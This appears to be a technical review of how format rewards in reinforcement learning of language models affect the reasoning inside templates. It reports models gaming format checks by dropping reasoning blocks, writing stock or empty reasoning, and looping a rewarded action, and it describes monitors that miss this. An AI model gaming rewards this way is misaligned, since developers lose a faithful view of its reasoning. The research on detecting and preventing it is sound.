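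A separate score for the content inside a template could extend the training signal to it, but the effect depends on how developers combine that score with the answer reward. Tan and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning. Multiplying this grade by the answer reward gave a peak accuracy of 46.7% on the competition problems in OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for the answer reward alone. Normalising the grade separately, among correct outputs only, gave 51.3%.

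### The best case for a format reward

A format reward can increase the amount of real content if outputs that pass the format check already contain more of it. Suppose half of a model's outputs pass, and 80% of those have a real plan, compared with 30% of the rest. Overall, 55% of outputs then have a real plan. If an update raises the pass rate to 60% and changes nothing else, that share rises to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, although the reward depends only on format.

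Soubki and colleagues express such side effects with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For a trait that depends only on the text, it is

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures the trait in an output, ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is their covariance. In the example, s is 1 for a real plan and 0 otherwise, and the covariance is 0.05. The share of real plans stops rising at 80%, when every output passes. A format reward alone cannot systematically raise the share above what it was among passing outputs, and it does not keep the share there afterwards.

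Real plans could be more common among passing outputs because of what the model learned earlier. It has probably read many documents in which the word "plan" introduces an actual plan. Since it computes each token from the text so far, writing a plan tag makes a real plan more likely to follow, and a reward for the tag indirectly encourages the plan. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Echo Chamber*. They trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data and found that reinforcement learning consistently amplified patterns from that data. But models of different sizes settled on different patterns, so reinforcement learning may not amplify a useful association even if it is in the data.

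The argument holds only if the model knows the association and applies it to the question at hand. The base model that Zheng and colleagues trained never used their parallel tags, so they had to teach the layout with examples. When they prompted a stronger model to write those examples, about 84% of its outputs on easy problems had a valid parallel layout, but none did on hard ones. The association must also survive training, which updates the model on the text after a tag as well as on the tag itself. As their model trained, its parallel blocks moved steadily later in the solution. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from using the blocks to explore approaches to using them to verify an answer the model had already found.

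Early updates can also reinforce content that happened to accompany a reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right 25% of the time or less, the model did not learn to follow them. In a second experiment, they tracked a model's internal features during mathematics training. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally grew stronger, but levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept improving. If plans behave similarly, those that accompany a valid layout would be strengthened mostly early in training. Some outputs must contain real plans from the start, because training cannot reinforce a trait that no output shows.

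The answer reward can sustain content for longer if the task needs written steps. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes a problem as a search. Finding one correct solution among 1,024 candidates takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of information, and effective reasoning gains more of those bits with each token. An answer reward favours such reasoning because it succeeds more often. Filler gains no bits, so the reward disfavours it if the model can't make up the difference elsewhere. On the pencil problem, a model that can't do the arithmetic in one step needs its work section, but it can solve the problem without a plan.

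A modest benefit from real plans gives only a weak training signal. Suppose every output passes the check, half have real plans, and accuracy is 80% with a real plan and 76% with filler, a gap within the range Wang and Zhang measured with generic preplans. The average advantages of the two kinds of output differ by about 0.1, while individual outputs get 0.53 if correct and −1.88 if wrong. It would take about 215 outputs of each kind for the accuracy gap to equal its sampling error. DeepSeek's batches of 512 outputs are large enough, so the signal could add up over thousands of steps. But it disappears if the model learns to solve the problems equally well after filler.

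### Forces on content once every output passes

At full compliance, the answer reward acts on content only through differences in accuracy. A KL penalty acts on it directly. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal result of training is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Here π₀ is the reference model and R(y) is the output's total reward. If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential cancels from their ratio, so π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B). When the reference model writes A twice as often as B, the penalty pulls the trained model back towards that ratio. It therefore resists a drift to filler, but it would resist a drift to real plans just as much.

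Small differences in accuracy shift this balance only slightly. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the ideal result approaches the reference model restricted to outputs that earn the reward. If the reference model writes real plans twice as often as filler, and plans lead to correct answers 80% of the time and filler 76%, the ratio of plans to filler in the ideal result is 2 × 80/76, or about 2.1 to 1. If filler led to correct answers only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 16 to 1.

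Real training may not reach this ideal. Dymetman argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal exactly, a small β pushes training towards a few passing outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent concentration on one strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough, relative to β. DeepSeek's penalty protected the original content even less, because the company replaced the reference model about 25 times over 10,400 steps.

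*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that when reasoning collapses into filler, the KL penalty summed over all tokens grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length, if the text departs from the reference model at a constant fraction of positions. This might make longer reasoning safer from collapse, but GRPO as Tan and colleagues write it averages the penalty over each output's tokens, which cancels the growth.

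Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that a KL penalty already contains such a bonus, along with a term that favours outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. The bonus alone would discourage a model from writing the same filler every time, but it doesn't depend on what the outputs mean, so ten equally likely filler plans would earn a larger bonus than one real plan that the model always writes.

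Training can favour filler even without a length reward. Many versions of GRPO average each output's update over its tokens. *What Broke & Why* explains that this dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers. It also dilutes the reward for long correct ones. If output A has 120 tokens, output B has 80, and both have an advantage of 1, each token gets a weight of 0.0083 in A and 0.0125 in B. A reward for brevity would widen this gap.

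## Experiments that add, remove or isolate the format reward

In theory, a format reward matters while a model still makes format errors and has little effect once every output is formatted correctly. Researchers can test this with an ablation, repeating a training run without one part of the reward. Most ablations so far measure accuracy and format compliance, and few examine what the model writes inside the template, so they are better evidence of whether training preserves the tags than of whether it preserves the reasoning.

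### Removing the format reward and keeping the answer reward

A model can keep using tags without a format reward if the answer reward depends on them. *Video-ToC* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about videos, with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. A correct answer outside its tags may earn nothing, so the answer reward already discourages some format errors. Every test output followed the layout whether or not training had included a format reward, and accuracy on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in videos, reports nearly identical training curves with and without the format reward. The paper attributes this to the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL, already supporting both pairs of tags.

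Tags can disappear if the answer checker does not require them. In an informal experiment from June 2026, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, was trained on 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for the final answer in tags, but the answer reward accepted the correct number anywhere in the output. With this reward alone, format compliance fell from 39.0% to 6.2% in 100 steps, while accuracy, judged by the last number in the output, rose from 25.8% to 33.5%. With a weight of 0.7 on the answer and 0.3 on the format, compliance rose to 83.8% and accuracy to 32.5%. The experiment used a single random seed, so chance could explain the one-point difference in accuracy, but probably not the much larger difference in compliance.

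In other systems, accuracy fell without the format reward. *ATLAS* (2026), on visual reasoning, attributes a small drop to final answers that a program could no longer reliably parse, so the reasoning itself may not have got worse. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports a larger drop on school mathematics problems in several languages. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports mixed results from an ablation on models that judge other models' responses, which set the weight of the format reward to zero and changed nothing else.

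| Source | Benchmark | Accuracy with format reward (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ATLAS* | BLINK | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, 7B model | MGSM | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | JudgeBench | 49.7 | 42.9 |
| Same | RewardBench | 79.7 | 77.9 |
| Same | RMB | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Same | RM-Bench | 59.3 | 60.9 |

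The judge experiment is the most relevant to reasoning. According to the paper, a judge trained without the format reward tends to skip its reasoning and go straight to the decision. *Think Twice* reported the same behaviour. Judges may be especially prone to it because a verdict has only a few possible values, so a guess is often right and the answer reward gives a weak incentive to reason. But the judge trained without the format reward did better on two of the four benchmarks, so the reasoning that the format reward preserved did not always help.

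A format reward is harder to replace when one model has to learn several templates. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trains a model on mathematics problems with various prompts, some of which require a particular layout. The answer checker looks only for a boxed expression, so the answer reward does not keep the layouts distinct. Each required layout therefore has its own format reward, and prompts that require no layout get a constant score of 1, which cancels out within a group. According to the paper, without these rewards the model ignores the requested layouts and training collapses prematurely. The check for DeepSeek-style tags ignores their order because the model learned the correct order without being rewarded for it.

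### Training on the format reward alone

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, removed the answer reward instead. Their format reward was 1 if the solution followed the usual conventions and a symbolic mathematics program could parse its answer, and 0 otherwise. For about the first 15 steps, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose as fast as it did with an answer reward. Those steps accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. Accuracy under the format reward then barely changed, even after 100 steps.

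The final gap depended on the starting model. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows the improvement from the format reward as a share of the improvement from the answer reward.

| Starting model | Before training (%) | Answer reward (%) | Format reward (%) | Share of improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
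| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B, based on Llama | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |

Much of the improvement probably came from answers that the program previously could not read. In a separate test on 500 MATH problems, 87.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's outputs had the correct format before training and 61.7% had the correct answer. If malformed outputs never counted as correct, accuracy among well-formed outputs was 61.7/87.3, or 70.7%. Format-only training raised the share of well-formed outputs to 96.3%. If those outputs had remained equally accurate, overall accuracy would have risen to 0.963 × 70.7%, or 68.1%. It actually rose to 70.1%, so better formatting can account for about three quarters of the improvement.

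The answer reward improved the content more. It raised accuracy to 74.0% and compliance to 95.0%. By the same calculation, 77.9% of well-formed outputs were correct, compared with 72.8% after format-only training. Neither reward seems to have taught the model to solve many new problems. With 64 attempts at each problem, the original and format-only models each solved 94.0% of them at least once, and the answer-trained model solved 94.4%.

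Xin and colleagues also added a length reward that peaked at half the maximum length. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% using the answer reward. Words associated with checking and reconsidering became more common, especially on hard problems. But more of these words did not necessarily mean better performance, and the model sometimes repeated phrases, possibly because the length reward encouraged it.

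*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an even weaker check, which gave a reward of 1 to any output with a non-empty boxed expression. After 300 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had gained 13.8 percentage points on the same 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points from the answer reward. A reward assigned at random raised the score by 21.4 points, so the 13.8-point gain cannot be attributed entirely to rewarding the format.

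The two format-only results for this model are closer than they look. Shao and colleagues measured 71.4% accuracy at step 150, and Xin and colleagues, who used the same training data, reported 72.6% on the same problems. The 13.8-point gain at step 300 corresponds to only 63.2% accuracy, so the model apparently lost some of its early improvement.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained Python, although it could not run the code. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for solutions in ordinary language. By step 150 of format-only training, 466 of 500 solutions contained Python, up from 325. When the researchers gave the format reward only to outputs without the word "python", accuracy no longer improved.

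OLMo2-7B-SFT also used Python often, in 98% of its solutions, but it was less accurate with Python (21.0%) than in ordinary language (40.0%). The format reward alone lowered its accuracy, and excluding Python brought a gain of 8.9 points. The format check was the same for both models and did not depend on whether a solution used code.

The informal GSM8K experiment also included a format-only run, which did much worse. Compliance rose from 43.8% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Most of that fall happened within 20 steps, by which point compliance was 96.8% and accuracy was 6.0%.

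None of these checks requires any reasoning, since a made-up number in a box or between answer tags would pass. The results differ mainly because the models tended to write different things when they passed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, usually reached a well-formed answer by writing a solution, so complete solutions became more common as well-formed answers did. The half-billion-parameter model could probably pass most easily by cutting its working short, because its outputs were limited to 512 tokens and a solution that ran over would have no closing answer tag. Its passing outputs may therefore have contained less working than its failing ones, which would make the covariance in the Price equation negative.

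A later version of *Spurious Rewards* emphasises a bias in GRPO that amplifies behaviours that are already highly likely in the model. Shao and colleagues linked this bias in their random-reward runs to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Xin and colleagues chose their batch sizes to avoid the bias, and the model they trained with only a format reward still improved. A format reward can evidently help without this bias, by making outputs that pass the format check more common.

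### Accepting an answer without a reasoning block

In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) varied what the format check accepted. Their strict check required a reasoning block followed by an answer block. A looser check also accepted several such pairs in a row, or an answer block alone. They trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and logic, and tested three training methods, including a variant of GRPO.

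In every run with the loose check, the model stopped using the reasoning block and wrote only an answer block. The strict check led to higher accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 24. On GSM8K, Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6% with the strict check and 86.4% with the loose one.

The loose check gave the full format reward even when the model left out its reasoning block and output only an answer. The experiment therefore shows what happens when omitting the reasoning still earns the format reward, which is different from removing that reward altogether.

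An answer-only output also has fewer tags to get wrong. In this experiment, a valid format earned 3 and an invalid one −4, while a correct answer earned 3 and a wrong one −5. If a model's outputs with a reasoning block pass the format check 90% of the time and its answer-only outputs pass 98% of the time, their expected format rewards are 2.3 and 2.86, a difference of 0.56. A correct answer scores 8 more than a wrong one, so the model could lose almost 7 percentage points of accuracy by dropping its reasoning block and still earn a higher total reward.

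*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes a similar argument about medical answers scored against a list of criteria. If a correct decision about the urgency of a case earns as many points as a reminder to drink water, the reward does not favor the decision, even though it is much harder to get right. The paper tests this incentive without any training, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Deleting the critical recommendation barely lowered the reward. Developers could test a format reward in the same way, by emptying the reasoning blocks of existing outputs and rescoring them.

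The strict and loose runs also used different prompts, which could account for some of the difference in behaviour and accuracy. The strict prompt told the model to think first and then answer, while the loose prompt said that it could think if it did not feel comfortable answering. Sanyal and colleagues describe the loose wording as neutral, but it presents reasoning as a fallback.

A model can still write out its reasoning after it stops producing a reasoning block. Sanyal and colleagues print three outputs from a model trained with the loose check. Two contain working inside the answer block, and one of these begins with a plan to find the area of a circle first. The third contains only the number 10. All three answers are wrong, whereas the model trained with the strict check solved all three problems. A count of reasoning blocks would treat all three outputs as having no reasoning, though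 three examples are too few to show how often the model moved its reasoning into the answer block.

#### Nested formats and larger rewards

In a second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues rewarded three formats at once. The easiest required a boxed answer, the next required that answer to be inside answer tags, and the hardest also required a reasoning block. The three rewards were equal, and an output in the hardest format earned all of them. The models learned the easiest format first, usually within 200 to 300 steps, and then the next.

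The paper contradicts itself about whether the models learned the hardest format. The introduction says they never did, but the results section says the reward for that format started to climb once the models had made good progress on the second one, and the caption of the training curves says they mastered it last. The results section and the caption describe the curves directly, so they are more reliable than the introduction, and the models probably did learn the full template.

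The researchers then made the hardest format worth four times as much as the easiest and twice as much as the middle one. The models again learned the boxed answer first and made little progress on the other two formats for 150 to 200 steps, after which the rewards for both rose together. According to the abstract, the format collapse persists with rewards up to four times larger, but these curves show a delay, which would be expected if few early outputs satisfied the harder formats.

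#### An exclusive choice

A third experiment made the formats mutually exclusive, so an output could earn the reward for only one. All the models ended up using the easiest format, although the prompt asked for reasoning and answer tags. Sanyal and colleagues treat this as the clearest evidence that training pushes models toward simple formats.

The patterns in the paper's appendix make this result less clear. The easiest one requires only that the output end with a boxed answer, so a page of careful working in ordinary prose would pass. A model that uses this format gives up the tags, but not necessarily the reasoning. The hardest pattern, as printed, does not allow a line break between the reasoning block and the answer block, so some outputs with a readable template would fail it. The rewards for the two tagged formats stayed at their initial negative values throughout. The models evidently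 produced too few passing examples for training to reinforce, so they may never have had a real choice between three equally rewarded formats.

#### The effect of the KL penalty

Sanyal and colleagues also repeated the loose-check experiment with two KL penalties. With a weight of 0.1, the model moved far from the starting model, shortened its outputs and received a high reward. With a weight of 0.3, it stayed closer to the starting model and did not learn the shortcut. In one run, at around step 600, the model's divergence from the starting model suddenly increased, its reward rose and its outputs became much shorter. The researchers attribute the rise in reward to the format reward rather than to better answers, which suggests that the model had still been failing even the loose check fairly often.

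A strong enough penalty can thus protect a reasoning block, although it also limits changes that developers want. DeepSeek and Xin et al. both used a weight of 0.001. Weights are not exactly comparable between training systems, but a penalty that small would probably offer much less protection.

### Fewer actions, and shorter reasoning in an intact template

A format reward can also discourage useful work if each additional step risks a format error. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to examine long videos over several turns. In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and chooses an action, such as requesting frames from part of the video or giving its final answer. With a format reward, the number of actions fell rapidly early in training.

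He and colleagues explain that a model can reliably earn a large format reward, comparable to the answer reward, by answering immediately, even with a guess. Any other action risks a format error and a reward of zero. If 5% of turns contain an error, a one-turn output is valid 95% of the time, but a five-turn output only 77%. The researchers dropped the format reward because an invalid action already ended the attempt and forfeited the answer reward. They show the decline in actions as a training curve without exact figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

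Rewarding the actions themselves caused the opposite problem. When every action earned a bonus regardless of the answer, the model sometimes repeated one simple action in a loop, and its reasoning became meaningless. *ATLAS* found a similar problem with special tokens meant to support visual reasoning. The model earned a reward for using them, and without a penalty for overuse it wrote up to 18.7 per output. Accuracy on BLINK fell from 51.3% to 47.0%. As with Open-R1's step markers, the model could easily add these tokens without doing the reasoning they were supposed to represent.

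In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision model to operate a mobile phone, first on worked examples and then with GRPO and a format reward. The model kept using the template, but its reasoning became shorter. After the worked examples alone, it wrote an average of 181 tokens per step and chose the right type of action 67% of the time. After GRPO, it wrote 88 tokens and chose the right type 74% of the time. It got both the type and the details of the action right 60% of the time, up from 12% before GRPO.

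The model may have halved its reasoning blocks by removing repetition, and nobody judged the content of the shorter blocks, so the halving doesn't establish a loss of reasoning. In unfamiliar kinds of app, the average output for a whole task rose from 3,572 tokens after the worked examples to 3,664 after GRPO. Reasoning was still useful in this task, since a version trained with GRPO but without a reasoning block chose the right type of action only 58% of the time.

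Wang and colleagues also tried to get the model to leave the reasoning block empty when a question was easy. When the prompt asked for this, the model left the block empty only twice on geometry problems and never on the phone tasks, across training and testing. An explicit reward for an empty block stayed at zero for the first 100 steps because the model never produced one. The models in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments dropped their reasoning blocks without any examples of this, but the prompt made reasoning optional and the check accepted outputs without the block.

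This changed when the model was given worked examples. The researchers replaced a random half of the reasoning blocks in those examples with blank lines, then trained the model with GRPO and the usual rewards for format and correctness. Empty blocks became more common during training on all three kinds of task. The share of empty blocks rose quickly when 20% of the examples had them, and stayed fairly stable when 80% did. On a task that involved counting objects in pictures, the model reached 98.5% accuracy with an average output of 28 tokens, compared with 93.5% and 227 tokens for ordinary GRPO. Some of the extra accuracy may have come from the worked examples, which the ordinary GRPO model did not have for this task. But the model could evidently count most of the objects without writing anything between its reasoning tags.

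## Reasoning that stops depending on the question

A model can keep writing varied text in its reasoning block after that text has stopped depending on the question. The most detailed evidence comes from two papers on agents, which are models that act over several turns and see the result of each action. Both papers used a format penalty of 0.1 points for outputs without valid tags.

### Fading reasoning in *RAGEN*

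In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box across a grid onto a target but cannot pull it. In FrozenLake, it crosses slippery ice to a goal, and in WebShop, it buys products from a simulated online shop. In Bandit, it chooses once between two gambling arms with suggestive names, such as Dragon and Phoenix. A reversed version gives the arms payoffs that contradict their names.

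The models' outputs became much shorter during training. The table shows average lengths in tokens, and the last column is for models trained without reasoning.

| Task | Before training | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 200, no reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 | 60.0 |
| Bandit | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 | 12.4 |
| Bandit, reversed | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 | 13.0 |

The token counts probably include the answer, since lengths are also reported for the models without reasoning. If so, an output on ordinary Bandit contained only about five tokens of reasoning by step 200. More reasoning remained in outputs on the reversed version, where the names are misleading.

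Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning faded because the reward often failed to distinguish coherent reasoning from successful trial and error. In one Sokoban game, the model planned to "push the target", which the rules don't allow, and still solved the puzzle two turns later. Reasoning also made little difference to the success rate on Sokoban, which was 21.5% with it and 20.7% without. It helped more on Bandit, where the model scored 100% with reasoning and 81% without.

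The wording became repetitive too. Before training, the model compared what dragons and phoenixes symbolise. After 150 steps, it wrote variations on "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason. Wang and colleagues call this failure an "Echo Trap". But Dragon has the higher average reward in every game, so the model would gain nothing by reasoning about the choice again. Repeated wording is stronger evidence of a problem when different questions need different answers.

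### Two kinds of variety

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate variety in wording from dependence on the question. They use the term template collapse for reasoning that keeps the first but loses the second. Let X be the context, which is everything the model can see when it starts to reason, and let Z be the reasoning it writes, without the tags. Then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

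H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning, which measures its total variety across all contexts. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains for a given context, such as across repeated attempts at the same puzzle. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the context that produced it.

Suppose a model sees four puzzles equally often, and that all the texts it might write for a puzzle are equally likely. Entropy in bits is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible texts, so eight texts give 3 bits. Wang and colleagues describe four regimes, which would look like this:

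| Regime | What the model writes | Variety for one puzzle, H(Z given X) | Dependence on the puzzle, I(X; Z) | Total variety, H(Z) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diverse reasoning | Eight wordings of a different plan for each puzzle | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Template collapse | The same eight stock texts for every puzzle | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Compressed reasoning | One specific plan for each puzzle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
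| Low-entropy collapse | One stock text for every puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers commonly monitor the variety for a given context. In this example it is 3 bits for both diverse reasoning and template collapse, so the monitor would show no change if a model moved from one to the other. Total variety would fall from 5 bits to 3, but it would fall just as far if the model kept a specific plan for each puzzle and used two wordings instead of eight. Low-entropy collapse is easier to detect. An example is the model that Yu and colleagues trained on futoshiki, which ended up writing only "reasoning process here".

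Encouraging variety can even reduce the reasoning's dependence on the question. If an entropy bonus adds 1 bit of variety to the reasoning for each puzzle but only 0.4 bits to the variety across all puzzles, the equation implies that dependence falls by 0.6 bits. Collapse can also be partial. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share α of the reasoning comes from a source that ignores the question, at most 1 − α of the original dependence remains. A model that uses stock text 30% of the time therefore keeps at most 70% of that dependence.

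### Matching reasoning to its question

Mutual information is impractical to calculate exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a batch of P prompts, with several reasoning texts for each, and calculate how likely the model is to write each text after each prompt. This requires no new text and no second model. They then match each text to the prompt after which it is most likely, and the share matched to their own prompt is the retrieval accuracy. If the reasoning no longer depends on the prompt at all, retrieval accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P, or 1.56% with 64 prompts.

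A second measure records how much better a text fits its own prompt than the average prompt:

score = (1/|Z|) · [log p(Z | X_own) − log((1/P) · Σ p(Z | X_j))]

Here |Z| is the length of the text in tokens, and the sum covers all P prompts. A text that fits every prompt equally well scores zero.

This small example uses four prompts: the pencil problem, a train journey, the area of a garden and a discounted price. The model wrote both texts below in response to the pencil problem. The middle columns show the probability of each text after each prompt, in millionths.

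| Reasoning text | Pencils | Train | Garden | Discount | Own prompt divided by average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Find how many pencils there are, then subtract those given out." | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.88 |
| "I will read the problem carefully and solve it step by step." | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 |

The first text clearly belongs to the pencil problem. Before dividing by length, it scores log₂(3.88) = 1.96 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four prompts. The stock sentence scores log₂(1) = 0. In practice, tiny differences would determine which prompt fits it best, and that would be the pencil problem about a quarter of the time. Ten different stock sentences would each give the same result, so the test still detects stock sentences when their wording varies.

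A high score can be misleading. "This problem is about pencils" would be easy to match to its problem but contains no plan. In later turns, the context includes the model's earlier reasoning, so a text might match its own context only because it repeats an earlier phrase. Wang and colleagues also calculate versions for the first turn only, which avoid this problem. A low score can be misleading too, because a sound general plan would fit all four problems if they all called for finding a total and subtracting. The test also does not show whether the answer depends on the reasoning. That requires measures such as the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), which is based on cutting the reasoning short.

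### Dependence during training

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 steps, with eight prompts per step and 16 outputs per prompt. Wang and colleagues reused Sokoban and FrozenLake, and added MetaMathQA mathematics questions and a number game called Countdown. Further tasks covered web search, shopping and programming. If the matching test used only the eight prompts in a training step, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time rather than 1.56%.

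In runs without their remedy, retrieval accuracy fell early in training, before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high or rose. A developer who watched only entropy and success would have noticed the problem late. The loss was not always complete, since retrieval accuracy on Sokoban was still 54% at the step with the highest success rate. *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work by Wang, Gui and colleagues, describes accuracy falling towards chance under collapse. On Sokoban, any such fall must have come after the model's best performance.

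Wang and colleagues then compared runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses and amounts of filtering (their remedy). Across these runs, task success had a Spearman rank correlation of +0.39 with the best of their dependence measures, and between −0.11 and −0.14 with entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and some of it may reflect the filtering, which tended to raise both dependence and success. These figures support replacing entropy as the main monitor, but the correlation is too weak for a developer to infer success from dependence alone.

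Reasoning also became shorter in all eight panels of a figure on output length, which Wang and colleagues treat as a behavioural sign of template collapse. The panels cover seven environments, including some from other projects such as VAGEN, on visual agents. Sokoban appears twice, with and without filtering, and reasoning shortened even with the filtering, which was supposed to preserve dependence on the question. Length is a poor substitute for the matching test because a model may just be removing repetition, as in the phone experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues.

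### Similar rewards as a possible cause

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to questions whose outputs all earn similar rewards. They divide each update into a task gradient, which comes from the rewards, and a second part from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which do not depend on the rewards. For a question x, they prove that

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) · √E[‖s‖² | x]

The left side is the size of the task gradient, and Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for that question. The vector s is the direction to move the model's parameters to make a particular output more likely. The task gradient is the average of s weighted by the advantage, so it must be small if all the advantages are close to zero.

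With an answer reward alone, the first factor is 0.5 when half the outputs are correct, 0.22 when 95% are, and zero when all or none are. The KL and entropy terms stay about the same size. Wang and colleagues argue that when the first factor is small, these terms dominate the update and push the reasoning towards text that would suit any question.

To test the role of reward variance, they ranked the Sokoban prompts by that variance at each step and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking.

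| Prompts used for training | Success rate (%) | Dependence measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest reward variance | 21.1 | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0 | 0.73 |

This is good evidence that prompts with varied rewards help keep reasoning tied to the question. The evidence is weaker that the KL and entropy terms cause reasoning to lose that tie. *RAGEN-v2*, a draft of the same paper by Wang, Gui and colleagues, plots the task gradients under one training method on a scale that runs to 24, and the KL and entropy gradients on a scale that stops at 0.1. The task gradient would have to fall below half a percent of the top of its scale before the other terms could dominate. According to the caption, substantial task gradients persist even when reward variance is near zero, but the main text describes them as nearly vanishing.

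In the appendix's comparison, adding KL or entropy terms also kept the reasoning's dependence on the question stable, while dependence fell sharply in the run with none of the interventions. Another proof in the paper shows that a model close enough to its reference model must have a similar level of dependence. A strong KL penalty should therefore protect whatever dependence the model had at the start.

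Chance differences between sampled outputs may be a better explanation. The bound applies to advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. That division cancels the factor √Var(R | x), so the ceiling on the task gradient no longer shrinks as rewards become more similar, unless they are all exactly equal. Wang and colleagues prove that, if rewards are partly random, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is proportional to 1/Var(R | x), so it grows as the variance falls. When rewards barely differ, an update can therefore strongly reinforce stock text that scored slightly higher by chance.

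### Training on prompts with varied rewards

The proposed remedy is to skip prompts with little variation in reward. At each step, the program ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The total is 10, so the program keeps only the first two, which add up to 9. In one Sokoban experiment, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight.

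The table shows the highest success rate Qwen2.5-3B reached during training with PPO, which estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group average.

| Task | Without filtering (%) | With filtering (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 12.9 | 28.9 |
| FrozenLake | 67.0 | 77.9 |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| Countdown | 97.9 | 97.9 |

Filtering also reduced the time per step by 26% to 41% in a separate comparison on Sokoban, because fewer outputs entered the update. The size of the gain from filtering is uncertain, since it ranges from 8 to about 20 percentage points across several tables that appear to show the same Sokoban comparison.

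Under GRPO, filtering lowered success on FrozenLake by 3.0 points, although the abstract of *RAGEN-2* describes the improvement from filtering as consistent. The draft reported a gain of 2.3 points on FrozenLake. The published average gain for GRPO, 3.7 points, is consistent with that earlier figure; with the new figure, the average would be about 2.4. The filter also stopped helping on FrozenLake when Wang and colleagues made movement on the ice much more random. Rewards then varied mostly by luck, so high reward variance no longer identified useful prompts.

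Another set of Sokoban runs shows how far success can diverge from the reasoning's dependence on the question. Collapse here means a success rate below 1% at any point in training.

| Prompts kept | Highest success rate (%) | Retrieval accuracy at that step (%) | Collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 17 | 54 | Yes |
| Top prompts, up to 90% of total reward variance | 38 | 84 | No |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest reward variance | 45 | 36 | No |
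| Selected by length instead of reward variance | 16 | 91 | Yes |

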